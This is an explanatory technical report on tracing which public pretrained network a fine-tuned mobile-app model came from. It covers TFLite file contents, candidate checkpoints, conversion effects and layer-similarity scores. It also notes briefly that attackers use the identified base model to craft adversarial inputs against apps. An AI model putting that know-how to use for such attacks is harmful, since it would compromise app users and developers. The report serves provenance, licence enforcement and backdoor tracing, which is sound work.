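# Identifying the public pretrained model behind a fine-tuned mobile app model

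## What is being identified, and what an app's model file reveals

Many mobile apps use a neural network that runs on the phone, for example to sort photos, recognise faces or read text. A neural network is a chain of calculation steps (layers), and its behaviour depends on a large set of learned numbers (weights). Learning the weights from scratch takes a lot of data and computing, so app developers often take an already trained public network, such as MobileNet or ResNet for images or BERT for text, and retrain part of it for their own task. The public network is the base model, and the file inside the app is the app model. Identifying the base model means working out which public network the app model came from.

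Mobile apps commonly use models fine-tuned from public pretrained ones. In *Robustness of on-device Models*, Huang, Hu and Chen (2021) collected 62,822 Android apps from image-related categories of Google Play and found 267 models in TFLite, Google's file format for models on devices. Of these, 182 were identical models from Google's Mobile Vision framework. Of the other 85, 61% shared more than 80% of their layer structure with a model on TensorFlow Hub, Google's public repository, and about half shared more than 43.93% of their parameters with one. The sample is several years old and leans towards photo apps, so these shares are only a rough guide to apps in 2026.

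### How a developer makes an app model

The developer starts from a checkpoint, which is a particular set of trained weights. Nearly all of the network is the backbone, which turns an input into features, or numbers that describe what is in the picture or sentence. The small final part, the head, turns those features into an answer. The head of a public image network may choose among 1,000 kinds of object. An app that recognises traffic signs needs different categories, so the developer replaces the head with a new one that has the right number of outputs.

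The developer then retrains the model. *Transfer learning & fine-tuning* (fchollet, 2020), a guide for the Keras programming library, recommends training the new head first while the backbone stays frozen. The developer can then choose to unfreeze some or all of the backbone and train it too, at a very low learning rate (in very small steps). Training only the head is called head-only training. Fine-tuning is partial if some of the backbone is also trained, and full if all of it is.

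TensorFlow's tutorial retrains MobileNetV2, a small image network from Google, on 2,000 photos to tell cats from dogs. It starts from a checkpoint trained on ImageNet, a research collection of 1.4 million images in 1,000 classes. Without its old head, the network has 154 layers and reduces each photo to 1,280 features. The new head has one weight per feature and one constant, 1,281 numbers in all.

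| Way of retraining | Backbone layers that keep their published weights | What changes |
|---|---|---|
| Head-only training | all 154 | the new head |
| Partial fine-tuning, as in the tutorial | the first 100 | the other 54 layers and the head |
| Full fine-tuning | none for certain | the whole backbone and the head |

Head-only training leaves the backbone's weights unchanged. In *Smart App Attack*, Huang and Chen (2022) followed the tutorial and compared the resulting model with the public one, which has 156 layers including its own head. They found that 154 of the 156 layers matched (about 98.72%).

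For partial fine-tuning, the tutorial leaves the early layers unchanged because they detect simple features that are useful for almost any picture. The later layers are more specific to the original data, so adapting them helps more. In the tutorial's run, this extra round of training raised accuracy on the validation photos from 97.5% to 98.5%, a gain small enough that a developer with an easy task may well skip it.

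The tutorial does not fully fine-tune its model, but the Keras guide does, using a larger image network, Xception. Its backbone has 20,861,480 numbers and its new head has 2,049, so training only the head changes about one number in ten thousand. After the guide unfreezes everything, 20,809,001 numbers can change. The remaining 54,528 are stored means and variances that the batch-normalization layers use to rescale their inputs. The guide keeps these fixed because updating them would destroy what the model had learned. It also uses a low learning rate, 0.00001. A developer who follows the guide should therefore end up with weights that differ from the published ones almost everywhere, though probably not by much.

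The literature uses these words loosely. Huang and Chen call it "feature extraction" when the developer freezes the first N − 1 of a network's N layers, and "fine-tuning" when the developer freezes fewer, but they call the resulting model fine-tuned in both cases. Someone who reads that an app contains a "fine-tuned MobileNet" therefore cannot tell whether the backbone changed at all.

Developers often make a model smaller before putting it in an app. *ModelDiff* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual techniques. Quantization stores the weights, and often the intermediate results, at lower precision, typically as 8-bit integers instead of 32-bit floating-point numbers. Pruning removes weights or whole channels that have little effect on the result. Distillation trains a new network to imitate the outputs or features of an existing one, without copying its weights. Each technique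 changes the evidence of the model's origin differently. Finally, the developer converts the model into a format that the phone can run.

### Architecture, checkpoint and retrained layers

Someone who asks "which public model is this?" may want to know the architecture (the arrangement of layers, without the learned numbers), the checkpoint, or which layers the developer retrained. People often confuse these questions and can mistake an answer to one for an answer to another.

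The architecture is the easiest to identify because it is in the model file. It determines how many weights each layer has and how the layers connect, but not the weights' values. Training normally begins from random numbers, so two separate training runs on the same architecture produce different weights. For example, the TensorFlow tutorial downloads a MobileNetV2 checkpoint that Keras distributes, while Google's documentation for its phone runtime offers a sample MobileNetV2 file with weights from torchvision, the image library of the PyTorch framework. Both are for the 1,000 ImageNet classes. An app model with the layers of MobileNetV2 could descend from either checkpoint, or from neither if the developer trained the network from scratch.

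Li and colleagues point out that two unrelated networks may have identical structures simply because both use the same public architecture. Closely related networks can also differ in structure, since a distilled network can have quite different layers from its teacher. In the survey by Huang and colleagues, 75% of the app models that closely resembled one another had the structure of MobileNet. In such a population, knowing that a model is a MobileNet does little to identify where its weights came from.

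An investigator can work out which layers a developer retrained only by comparing the app model with the checkpoint it started from. Suppose that an app model was made from the Keras checkpoint using the tutorial's partial fine-tuning. Its first 100 layers will match that checkpoint exactly, and the differences will begin after them. If the same model is compared with the torchvision checkpoint, every layer with weights will differ. An investigator who had only the torchvision file might conclude that the developer had fine-tuned the whole network from it, even though the two are unrelated. Counting identical layers cannot distinguish full fine-tuning from no relation, because both give a count close to zero.

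### What a TFLite file contains

Most studies of app models work with TFLite, though other formats exist, such as Apple's Core ML. The name has changed since the early studies. According to 9to5Google's *Google renames TensorFlow Lite to LiteRT, TensorFlow brand remains* (2024), TensorFlow Lite dates from 2017, and Google renamed it LiteRT in September 2024 because it had come to support models from PyTorch, JAX and Keras as well. In *LiteRT*, Wang, Parikh and colleagues (2026) announced in January 2026 that the runtime's new hardware acceleration was ready for production, and confirmed that LiteRT still builds on the .tflite file format.

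Google's documentation now lists LiteRT version 2.3.0 and recommends a new programming interface, while the older one remains for existing apps. According to Google's migration guide, an app can move to LiteRT by changing only the package name, and the version in Google Play services keeps "tflite" in its name. An auditor in 2026 will therefore see both names used for the same file format. Many apps could be relevant. Google's *Build once, run everywhere* claims more than 250,000 applications, but this is the company's own figure and does not separate retrained public models from the rest.

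The layout of the file is public. In the schema that TensorFlow (2017) maintains, a model consists mainly of operators (convolution, pooling, addition and so on) in the order in which they run, and of tensors, the blocks of numbers that go into and come out of them. Each tensor has a shape, a data type and a name, and for the weights there is also a pointer to the stored values. Huang and colleagues give an example from a real model:

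`MobilenetV1/Conv2d_0/Relu6, [1,112,112,32], uint8`

This is the output of the network's first convolution. The shape represents one image, a 112 by 112 grid of positions, and 32 channels. The values are 8-bit integers. Here the name reveals the architecture. But tensor names are only text, which the schema describes as an aid to debugging and to importing the model back into TensorFlow, so a name is weaker evidence than a shape or a weight.

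Shapes can also hint at the software that produced the model. TFLite's built-in operators take height and width before channels, while PyTorch usually puts channels first. Google's torchvision sample uses the PyTorch order, with an input of 1 × 3 × 224 × 224, where the 3 is the number of colour channels.

If the developer quantized the model, the file includes the parameters for getting back to ordinary numbers. For a stored integer q the schema gives the original value f as

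f = scale × (q − zero point).

For instance, if the scale is 0.0078125 and the zero point is 128, a stored value of 200 represents 0.5625. The recovered number is approximate because quantization rounded the original, but it can still be compared with a public checkpoint stored in 32-bit numbers.

Some files also contain a description in plain language. Google's *Adding metadata to LiteRT models* shows how developers can record a model's name, author, version, licence and required input scaling, and bundle a list of labels or a vocabulary with the model. For text models, TensorFlow's metadata schema has fields for the settings of a BERT tokenizer, which splits text into pieces. Google's worked example is named "MobileNetV1 image classifier" and lists "TensorFlow" as the author. If a developer shipped that file unchanged, an investigator could learn most of what they need from the metadata.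 However, the metadata is optional, and Google's tools accept models without it.

A model's labels reveal more about the app's purpose than about the model's origin. Google's *MediaPipe Model Maker* explains that retraining with the company's tool removes the old classification layers, and the new model recognises only the classes in the new data. A list of skin conditions therefore shows what the developer wanted the model to recognise, but not which backbone it uses. Huang and Chen note that such a list may also help an attacker find similar training data. The exception is a model that still has a public model's output classes, such as the 1,001 in Google's MobileNetV1 example, because its developer probably never replaced the head.

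The schema has no field for training history, such as the starting checkpoint, the training data or the list of frozen layers. A developer may mention the base model in the free-text description, but otherwise an analyst has to infer this history from the weights and the model's behavior.

A TFLite file also lacks a trainable form of the network, because the format is built for running models. Huang and Chen report that the official tool for converting TFLite files back into trainable TensorFlow models has been obsolete since TensorFlow 1.9. Conversion rules can be written by hand, but they consider such rules too narrow and too quick to go out of date, partly because developers can define their own operators. This hinders anyone who wants to train or attack the model directly, but it matters much less for identification, since the weights can be read from the file.

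### Who asks, and why

Attackers want to identify the base model so they can build a substitute for the app's model. Many attacks on image networks alter a picture slightly so that the network misclassifies it, and the efficient ones calculate the alteration from the network's gradients (how the output responds to small changes in the input). Attackers can readily get gradients from a public checkpoint but not from a TFLite file. Huang and Chen therefore look for the base model, retrain a copy of it to resemble the app model, and work out the altered pictures on the copy. To match the app model, they need the retrained layers as well as the checkpoint. Attackers who know the base model do better than those who guess.

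Owners of models have licences to enforce. Li and colleagues cite an estimate of $4.6 million for training one large language model, and give the example of a model under a non-commercial licence being misused in a commercial product. A complaint depends on whether the product uses the owner's checkpoint. If a competitor has trained the same architecture from scratch, the weights are not the owner's, however similar the two files look. A true match is not necessarily a breach either, because some licences permit commercial use, including the Apache 2.0 licence in Google's MobileNetV1 example.

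Security teams start with a public checkpoint that has a known flaw, such as a backdoor (hidden behaviour that a particular input triggers), and want to find and warn the developers of apps built on it. Li and colleagues point out that a model may inherit such defects from the one it came from. The architecture's name helps little here, because a backdoor planted in training is in the weights, and most apps with the same architecture may never have used the bad checkpoint. It also matters which layers were retrained. Head-only training leaves the whole backbone unchanged, including the flaw. Full fine-tuning may have weakened the flaw or left it intact, so the team would have to test the app model.

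## Choosing the candidates and making the files comparable

An investigator first chooses the candidate set, which is the group of public checkpoints to compare with the app model. No method can find a base model outside this set. Huang and colleagues used the 91 models they found on TensorFlow Hub. They set aside the identical Google app models and recorded the most similar candidate for each of the remaining 85. A search like this always produces a nearest candidate, even if the true base is missing. In that case, the nearest candidate may share the app model's architecture but have unrelated weights, so the investigator also needs a way to judge whether the match is real.

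The choice of candidates also affects what a survey seems to show about apps. Huang and colleagues found close structural matches for 43 of the 85 models, or 51% (the paper's introduction and conclusion give 61%). MobileNet classifiers accounted for 21 of these matches and a MobileNet object detector for another nine. None of the 43 was a text or speech model. Developers may have trained their text and speech models themselves, but the 91 candidates may also have included few models of these kinds. Apps from image-related categories would have had few text or speech models to match in any case.

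### Where public models are published

TensorFlow Hub has since moved to Kaggle Models, the model repository of the data-science site Kaggle. The Hub's old links now redirect there, and its Python library downloads mirrored copies from there. The collection had more than 2,300 TensorFlow models when Kaggle first took it in, according to Martins (2023) in *TensorFlow Hub ❤️ Kaggle*. Hugging Face, a site where anyone can publish a model, is much larger. *A Large-Scale Exploit Instrumentation Study of AI/ML Supply Chain Attacks* (2024) counted 555,755 model repositories there in March 2024. Many of these would be too large for a phone or irrelevant to a given app, but a set of 91 is still very small by comparison.

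For models that run on phones, Google directs developers to catalogues on Hugging Face and Kaggle. Its guide to pretrained models also lists the TensorFlow Model Garden. Google provides tools for converting models from torchvision, Keras and JAX as well. Some models on Hugging Face are already in the phone format. These include Google's MobileNet and, on the *LiteRT Community* page, a selfie-segmentation model from MediaPipe, Google's set of ready-made tasks for devices. An investigator may therefore find the same trained network in several places and formats.

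Old versions matter too, because an app may contain a model that its publisher has since replaced. *Towards Semantic Versioning of Open Pre-trained Language Model Releases on Hugging Face* (2024) reports an average of 3.53 changes per model for TFLite files and 1.44 for Core ML files. These figures are for language models, but publishers of image models can also change their files. Hugging Face keeps its repositories in git, a version-control system, so an investigator can usually retrieve the earlier files.

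### One name, many checkpoints

"MobileNetV2" is the name of a family of checkpoints. TensorFlow lists 22, all trained on ImageNet. They differ in width, a multiplier for the number of filters in each layer, and in the size of the input image. Four widths (0.35, 0.5, 0.75 and 1.0) each come in five input sizes from 96 to 224 pixels, and the two largest (1.3 and 1.4) come only in 224. The older MobileNetV1 has a similar range, with 16 checkpoints in Google Research's *MobileNets* release.

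An investigator can read the width from the app model's weight shapes, since a wider network has more weights. MobileNetV2 has 3.47 million parameters at width 1.0 and 1.66 million at 0.35. The weight shapes don't reveal the input size, because a convolution applies the same small filters to a picture of any size. All five checkpoints of width 1.0 therefore have 3.47 million parameters. Their weights still differ, and their ImageNet accuracy falls from 71.8% at 224 pixels to 60.3% at 96, so the investigator should include all five as candidates.

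Other publishers have trained the same architectures. Torchvision has its own MobileNetV2, and PyTorch reports 72.154% accuracy for its second set of weights. For ResNet-50, torchvision offers an old set of weights with 76.130% accuracy and a new one with 80.858%. A developer can ask for the "best available" weights, which currently means the new set. The same line of code can therefore fetch different weights at different times, so even the developer's source code may not show which checkpoint they used.

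Names are not consistent between publishers either. The number that TensorFlow treats as a width is called "depth" in the naming scheme on Hugging Face's *MobileNet V2* page. The Hugging Face team wrote that page's description, not the people who released the model. Some models with the same name also have different layers. *Discrepancies among Pre-trained Deep Neural Networks* (2023) shows this for the ResNet V2 50 in Keras and the one in the ONNX Model Zoo, another public collection. According to the same study, an engineer who picks the wrong collection may get a model that misclassifies over 500 more ImageNet validation pictures than a model with the same name from another collection.

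The training data can differ as well. The nine detector matches in the survey by Huang and colleagues suggest that a MobileNet backbone may come from an object detector trained on COCO, a collection of pictures with labelled objects. For an app model with the layers of MobileNetV2 at width 1.0, a reasonable candidate set would start with the five TensorFlow checkpoints and the two from torchvision, and then add detectors and segmentation models with the same backbone and any well-known fine-tuned versions. The investigator should record each candidate's publisher, version and file hash so that someone else can repeat the comparison.

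### Quick checks before comparing weights

Some checks take only minutes and occasionally settle the question. The investigator first confirms that the file is a model. In *Smart at what cost?*, Almeida, Laskaridis and colleagues (2021) looked for the text "TFL3", which appears near the beginning of TFLite files. An encrypted file fails this test, and the other checks must wait until someone recovers a readable copy of the model.

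#### File hash

A file hash is a short code computed from all the bytes in a file. Identical files have the same hash, and changing a single byte almost always changes it. If the app model has the same hash as a public file, the developer shipped the public model unchanged. We learn very little if the hash matches nothing, because the developer may have retrained the whole network or only added a licence notice to the metadata.

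Many app models are exact copies of others. In April 2021, Almeida and colleagues collected up to 500 of the most popular free apps in each Google Play category, 16,653 in all. They extracted 1,666 models from 342 of these apps and computed MD5 hashes of the models and their weights. Only 318 models, or 19.1%, were unique. The 182 identical Google models in the smaller survey by Huang and colleagues are another example. An investigator needs to identify a copied model only once, because the answer applies to every copy.

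But a match between two apps does not show where the model came from. Apart from the Google copies, Huang and colleagues found seven pairs of identical models, each pair shared by two apps. They suggest that both developers may have used the same public model, or one may have taken it from the other's app. The investigator still has to find a matching public file or an earlier release of one of the apps.

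Almeida and colleagues also hashed each layer separately, so they could detect an unchanged backbone under a new head. After they removed duplicates, 9.02% of the models shared at least 20% of their weights with another model in the sample, and 4.2% differed from another in at most three layers. They conclude that developers commonly retrain only the last layers of a public model. Their figures probably understate how many models have a public base. They compared app models with one another and not with public checkpoints, so they would have missed a base that only one app used. They would also have missed fully fine-tuned models, because exact layer hashes no longer match after full fine-tuning.

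These counts are over five years old, and newer surveys measure other things. In *Investigating White-Box Attacks for On-Device Models* (2024), researchers extracted 244 TFLite models from 173,905 Google Play apps published in 2021 and 2022 to test conversion tools. Liu, Zhuo and colleagues (2025), in *LLMAID*, found AI in 1,366 of 3,819 Android apps from 2019 to 2023, but they recorded what the AI did, not how many model files were copies. The share of duplicates in 2026 could be quite different.

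#### File name

Many developers give their models informative names. Almeida and colleagues worked out the purpose of 1,531 models and found that about 67% had names that hinted at the model, its task or both, such as `hair_segmentation_mobilenet.tflite`. A name like this gives the investigator a place to start, but it is weak evidence about the weights. Huang and colleagues list ten models that they consider fine-tuned from MobileNet V1 or V2, with a similarity score for each. All ten came from the 43 with a close structural match, so the low scores must reflect differences in the weights. Four of them show how little the name can say:

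| File name | What the app uses it for | Similarity to the closest public model |
|---|---|---|
| `mobilenet_v1_1.0_224_quant.tflite` | classifying ImageNet objects | 48.03% |
| `graph.tflite` | judging whether fruit has gone bad | 29.79% |
| `pokemon_mobilenetv2.tflite` | recognising Pokémon | 96.67% |
| `skin_cancer_best_model.tflite` | recognising skin cancers | 98.46% |

The first file has the standard name of a public checkpoint and still performs the same task, but fewer than half of its weights matched, possibly because the candidate set contained a different version, such as one without quantization. The skin-cancer model was the closest match of all ten, though its name doesn't include "MobileNet".

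#### Input shape, labels and metadata

The input shape helps rank the candidates. If an app model takes pictures of 96 × 96 pixels, the MobileNetV2 checkpoint trained at 96 is the natural first guess. However, the architecture accepts any size above 32 × 32, so a developer could have started from the 224 checkpoint and changed the input. Keras automatically loads the weights trained at 224 when a developer asks for a size that has no checkpoint of its own.

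An app model's labels help narrow the candidates mainly when the developer has kept the public model's classification head. Torchvision's ImageNet label list begins with "tench, goldfish, great white shark", and an app model with the same 1,000 labels is probably a general ImageNet classifier. The labels cannot identify the checkpoint, because every network trained on those 1,000 classes can use the same list.

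The metadata can also show how the app scales a picture's pixel values before passing them to the model, which is a clue to the model's origin. For torchvision's MobileNetV2, the app converts pixel values to between 0 and 1, subtracts an average and divides by a standard deviation (0.485 and 0.229 for red). For OpenVINO's *mobilenet-v2-1.4-224*, Intel's listing of a MobileNetV2 that came from TensorFlow, it subtracts 127.5 from the original pixel values and divides by 127.5. The red value of a pure white pixel becomes about 2.25 in the first scheme and 1 in the second. Finding either pair of constants in the metadata or the app's code points to a publisher but doesn't prove the match, since a developer who retrains the whole network can choose any scaling.

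A model's metadata may also disagree with the results of testing the file. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* (2026), a study of models on Apple devices, describes a family of Siri wake-word models whose name and metadata declare 8-bit compression. The study's strict test, which looks at the declared layer types and at weights stored in 16-bit form, did not count these models as quantized, but the study still treats them as compressed. An investigator who relied only on the metadata or only on the test could prepare the candidates incorrectly.

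### What conversion does to an unchanged backbone

If none of these checks identifies the pretrained model, the investigator has to compare the models' layers and weights. The public checkpoint is often in its original training format, while the app model has been converted. Conversion can make an untouched backbone look different, so a direct comparison may show changes that the developer never made.

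The simplest difference between the files is in their tensor names, which usually reflect the program that built the network. The same layer can have one name in Keras, another in PyTorch and a third in the converted file, so an investigator should pair layers by position and shape.

The number of layers can change too. According to Google's *LiteRT and TensorFlow operator compatibility*, the converter removes some operations and fuses others into their neighbours. Google lists bias addition, batch normalization and the activation functions ReLU and ReLU6 among the operations that usually disappear. Three Keras layers, a convolution, a normalization and an activation, can become a single operation in the app model, so a simple layer count could make the app model look much shorter than its own base. Almeida and colleagues note that whether an activation appears as a separate layer depends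 on the framework.

Converters also reorder the numbers inside a layer, because frameworks differ in how they order channels, height and width, for weights as well as for inputs. The first convolution in MobileNetV2 has 32 filters, each covering 3 × 3 positions in three colour channels. PyTorch stores these weights in the order filter, colour, height, width, and TFLite stores them as filter, height, width, colour. Mistakes can be easy to miss because both arrays have the shape 32 × 3 × 3 × 3. An investigator who compares them without reordering will get no error message, but most of the 864 numbers won't match.

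#### Batch normalization folded into the weights

Batch normalization causes the most trouble, because removing it changes the weights themselves. In the original network, each channel of a convolution's output goes through a normalization step. This step subtracts a stored mean, divides by the square root of a stored variance plus a tiny constant ε, multiplies by a learned scale γ (gamma) and adds a learned shift β (beta). Once training is over, all of these numbers are fixed. The converter can therefore fold them into the convolution, giving each weight w in the channel a new value:

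w′ = γ × w / √(variance + ε)

If b is the convolution's original bias (zero if it has none), the new bias is

b′ = β + γ × (b − mean) / √(variance + ε).

The converted network gives the same output as before, apart from rounding, with one step fewer.

For example, a channel might have two weights, 0.10 and −0.05. If γ is 1.2 and the square root is 0.5, the converter multiplies both weights by 1.2 / 0.5 = 2.4, so the app model contains 0.24 and −0.12. Subtracting the public weights gives 0.14 and −0.07. A method that relies on differences of zero would misclassify the layer as retrained, even though the developer has changed nothing.

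The two weights do keep their proportions. The first is still −2 times the second, so the channel's weight vector has become longer but points in the same direction. A comparison of directions would recognise the match. (If γ is negative, the vector points exactly the opposite way, which is just as easy to recognise.)

This works only if the investigator compares one channel at a time, because each channel has its own multiplier. Suppose a second channel has the weights 0.10 and 0.10 and a multiplier of 0.5, which makes both weights 0.05. Each channel still has the same direction as before. But if the investigator joins all four weights into one vector, the cosine similarity, which is 1 for vectors in the same direction, falls to about 0.80.

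#### Frozen weights with new statistics

Folding can also make a frozen layer look retrained. The stored mean and variance are running averages computed from the data passed through the network during training, and they can change while the convolution's own weights stay fixed. Keeping the normalization layers in inference mode, as the Keras guide does, prevents this. In PyTorch, if a developer only switches off a layer's gradients, its running averages can still change whenever the network is in training mode.

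In the two-weight example, suppose the new data are more varied and the square root rises from 0.5 to 0.6. The multiplier drops to 1.2 / 0.6 = 2, so the app model contains 0.20 and −0.10 where the converted public model has 0.24 and −0.12, even though nobody retrained the two original weights or γ. The app model no longer stores the old statistics separately, so an investigator who only subtracts the weights cannot tell this case from light fine-tuning. If every channel in a layer kept its direction, that would be strong evidence that the convolution itself stayed frozen.

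### Converting the candidates as well

The usual remedy is to run each candidate through the same converter as the app model and compare the results. If the backbone is unchanged and the converter settings are the same, both models go through the same fusing, reordering and folding, and the weights should agree.

Converting a TFLite model back to its original format is harder. *THEMIS* (2025) describes TFLite models as strictly read-only, with no way back to the original TensorFlow model. Tools can convert a TFLite file to PyTorch through the exchange format ONNX, but none can uniquely undo the folding. For example, weights of 0.24 and −0.12 could be 0.10 and −0.05 multiplied by 2.4, or 0.20 and −0.10 multiplied by 1.2, and the converted file does not show which.

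It can be difficult to know which converter the developer used, and with which settings. Google's conversion guide gives three ways to supply a TensorFlow model, optional optimizations such as quantization, and a setting that restores the TensorFlow 1.x converter. PyTorch and JAX models have their own converters. Old formats can also stay in use for a long time. *Harvesting Apple's Orchard* counts nine versions of the Core ML format among models on Apple devices, and the oldest is the most common, with 351 files against 34 for the newest. A developer may likewise have converted a model years ago with software that is now hard to install.

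An investigator can account for some conversion differences by converting each candidate in several plausible ways and first comparing these versions with one another. If two conversions of the same checkpoint differ by a certain amount, a difference of that size between the candidate and the app model is not evidence of retraining. Quantization adds rounding errors that the investigator has to allow for separately.

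An exact copy of the developer's conversion reproduces only the changes made after training, not any changes in normalization statistics while the developer was training the new head. The investigator should therefore still compare the direction of each channel as well as the raw weights.

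## Matching the layer structure

Once the candidates are in the same format as the app model, the investigator can compare each one with it layer by layer. It makes sense to compare structure first because this requires neither weights nor test pictures, so even a large candidate set takes little time. The comparison also shows which candidates to examine further, since subtracting one layer's weights from another's makes sense only if the two layers have the same shape.

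### Turning a model into a sequence

Huang and colleagues describe each model as a sequence of layers. They give each layer a code made up of its identifier (the tensor name from the file), output shape and data type. One of their codes is `MobilenetV1/Conv2d_0/Relu6,[1,112,112,32],uint8`. Huang and Chen used the same scheme a year later and give the example `MobilenetV1/Conv2d_0/Relu6,[1,112,112,16],float32`.

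Two layers match only if all three parts of their codes are identical. These two codes have the same name but different numbers of channels and data types, so they don't match. Partial matches don't count, so a first convolution with 16 channels, as in MobileNetV1 at half width, is treated as no more similar to one with 32 channels than a pooling layer is.

### Two scores for comparing sequences

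The 2021 score, from Huang and colleagues, uses the longest common subsequence. This is the longest list of layers that appears in both models in the same order, even if other layers come between them:

score = 2 × (longest common subsequence) / (total layers of both models).

The 2022 score, from Huang and Chen, uses the Levenshtein distance. This is the smallest number of changes that turns one sequence into the other, where each change adds, removes or replaces one layer:

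score = (total layers of both models − Levenshtein distance) / (total layers of both models).

Suppose one model has the layers A B C D and another has A B X D E. Their longest common subsequence is A B D, so the 2021 score is 6/9, or 0.67. Turning the first model into the second takes two edits, replacing C with X and adding E, so the distance is 2 and the 2022 score is 7/9, or 0.78.

In a more realistic case, the base model has 66 layers, the number Huang and colleagues give for MobileNetV1. A developer keeps 65 of them and replaces the old head with two new layers, so the app model has 67. The 2021 score is 130/133, or 0.977. The distance is 2, because one layer is replaced and one is added, so the 2022 score is 131/133, or 0.985.

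The scores differ because they treat replaced layers differently. A replaced layer leaves one unmatched layer in each model, which lowers the 2021 score by two points out of the total, but it counts as only one change in the 2022 score. An added layer lowers both scores by one point. The 2022 score is therefore never lower than the 2021 score, and the two are equal if one model is the other with extra layers. Huang and colleagues found such a pair. A model from a Google photo app had one more layer than a model from a GIF app and was otherwise the same.

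Huang and Chen say they chose the Levenshtein distance because developers add layers, which leaves sequences of different lengths. But the longest common subsequence also works on sequences of different lengths, so this is not much of a reason to prefer the newer score.

### What a score of 0.8 means

Both papers treat a score of 0.8 or more as a structural match, but that threshold is much easier to reach with the 2022 score. Neither paper reports this, but it follows from the formulas.

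If two models have n layers each, replacing every layer takes n changes, so the Levenshtein distance cannot exceed n. Two such models with no layers in common therefore get the minimum 2022 score of (2n − n) / 2n = 0.5, although Huang and Chen give the score's range as 0 to 1. For models of different lengths, the minimum is the shorter length divided by their combined length, which is about 0.23 for models with 20 and 66 layers.

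The next table applies both formulas to two 66-layer models. It assumes that the replaced layers match nothing in the other model.

| Replaced layers | 2021 score | 2022 score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 13 (20%) | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| 26 (39%) | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 66 (100%) | 0.00 | 0.50 |

Two models with the same number of layers can therefore differ in up to 20% of them and still reach 0.8 on the 2021 score, or in up to 40% on the 2022 score. An investigator using the 2022 formula would need a threshold of 0.9 to keep the 2021 paper's 20% limit on replaced layers.

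The evidence for the threshold is thin. Huang and colleagues say only that they set it experimentally. In a pilot study of real Android apps, Huang and Chen measured how similar each fine-tuned model's structure was to that of its pretrained model and settled on 80% as a baseline. They describe the apps as "numerous" but don't give a number.

A pilot study of related pairs can show how often a threshold would miss the true base model, but not how often it would accept a wrong one, because that requires scores for unrelated pairs. The study may also be partly circular. Outsiders rarely know for certain which public model a commercial developer used, so Huang and Chen may have had to rely on similarity to find the "corresponding" pretrained models.

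### When the layer codes are too strict

Comparing codes can also miss a true match. If an app model is an 8-bit version of a 32-bit public model, every code in one sequence may end in `uint8` and every code in the other in `float32`, so no layer matches. The 2021 score is then 0, and the 2022 score is 0.5 if the models have the same number of layers. These scores, too, come from the formulas and not from a published test. The codes can still agree if the developer quantized the weights but left the layer outputs in 32-bit form.

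Both papers compare the weights of two models only if their structural score is at least 0.8, so a mismatch like this can lead an investigator using either method to reject the true base without looking at its weights.

Changing the input size causes a similar problem, because the codes contain output shapes. If a developer starts from a MobileNet checkpoint trained on 224 × 224 pictures and sets the input to 96 × 96, the first convolution produces a 48 × 48 grid instead of 112 × 112. The later grids shrink too, up to a pooling layer near the end that outputs a single position for either input size. Nearly every code changes, even though the backbone may still have the public checkpoint's exact weights. Different tensor names can also prevent a match if the candidate came through a different framework.

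Converting the candidates with the app model's settings solves much of this. Alternatively, the investigator can leave out the data type, replace the name with the operator type (such as convolution or addition), and replace the output shape with the shape of the weights. These looser codes stay the same when the model is quantized or its input size changes. They also match more unrelated models, so a threshold chosen for the original codes no longer applies.

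### What the scores found in real apps

Huang and colleagues found 43 matches among 85 app models, counting a 2021 score of at least 0.8 as a match. Huang and Chen repeated the search with the 2022 score on a newer collection of 63,112 apps. They extracted 1,345 TFLite models, set aside 1,120 standard Google ones and identified a public base for 56 of the rest.

| Public model | Matches in the 2021 survey | Matches in the 2022 survey |
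|---|---|---|
| MobileNet V1 and V2 | 21 | 24 |
| SSD MobileNet V1, an object detector | 9 | 9 |
| DeepLabv3, which outlines objects in a picture | 7 | 17 |
| Google Mobile Object Localizer | 2 | 2 |
| Inception V3 | 2 | 2 |
| SqueezeNet | 1 | 1 |
| PoseNet, which finds body positions | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 43 | 56 |

Five of the seven rows are identical, so the two collections probably share many apps, and the second survey only weakly confirms the first. The share of matches fell from about 51% of the remaining models to about 25% (56 of 225), even though the 2022 score is more lenient. The mix of apps must have changed, and the 225 models may include duplicates that the first survey would have removed.

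The 2021 paper's introduction and conclusion give 61.18% instead of the correct 50.59%. The wrong figure probably comes from another part of the paper, where Huang and colleagues compared the app models with one another. They found that 52 models outside the identical group closely resembled another app model, and dividing 52 by 85 gives 61.18%.

*A First Look at On-device Models in iOS Apps* (2023) repeats the higher figure, citing the 2021 paper for the claim that over 60% of models in apps resemble a pretrained model from TensorFlow Hub. The better figure for structural matches is 43 of 85.

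The iOS study also uses the 2021 score and its 80% threshold, but it counts an iPhone app and its Android version as containing the same model only if the structural and weight scores are both 1. Many models in iPhone apps are in Apple's Core ML format, so the researchers converted the other models to Core ML where they could and then compared structure, weights and metadata. Where conversion failed, they looked for models with the same structure, gave both models the same inputs and required identical outputs.

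The researchers found 332 matching pairs. In 62 of them, the Android model was in TFLite format and the iPhone model was in Core ML. Comparing layer codes directly could easily have missed these 62, which is a good reason to convert the models first.

### Matching without names

Tensor names vary with the software and are easy to change, so an investigator can compare the models' graphs instead. Almeida and colleagues represent each app model as a graph in which layers are points and data flows are links, and they record the type of every layer.

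#### Counting layer patterns

In *I see models being a whole other thing*, Jiang, Kim and colleagues (2023) present DARA, a tool that predicts a model's type from its graph. They built it to find Hugging Face models with misleading labels, but the same approach can suggest a label for an unknown model. DARA runs the model on a dummy input and records which layers feed into which. It then counts each pair of neighbouring layer types. In one model that combines images and text, for example, a normalization layer feeds a linear layer 259 times. DARA also counts layer settings, such as the number of convolutions with a particular kernel size. A small neural network learns to predict the model's type from these counts.

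The test data were 4,108 Hugging Face models of 81 types, such as BERT or ALBERT. Using the pairs alone, DARA identified the type correctly 95.7% of the time. Adding the layer settings raised this to 98.8%. The best version reached 99.0% by replacing the counts with a language model that processes the whole sequence of layer types. It gained only 0.2 percentage points but took about 52 milliseconds per model instead of 0.19, not counting the time to load the model and extract its graph.

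Jiang and colleagues also tried to predict a more specific label, which Hugging Face calls the architecture and which combines the type with the task, as in "AlbertForQuestionAnswering". Accuracy was 63.7% with the counts, and the best result was 72.0%. DARA often confused models for answering questions with models for classifying text, because they can have the same backbone and differ only in the head. This confusion matters less for finding a base model, since developers usually replace the head.

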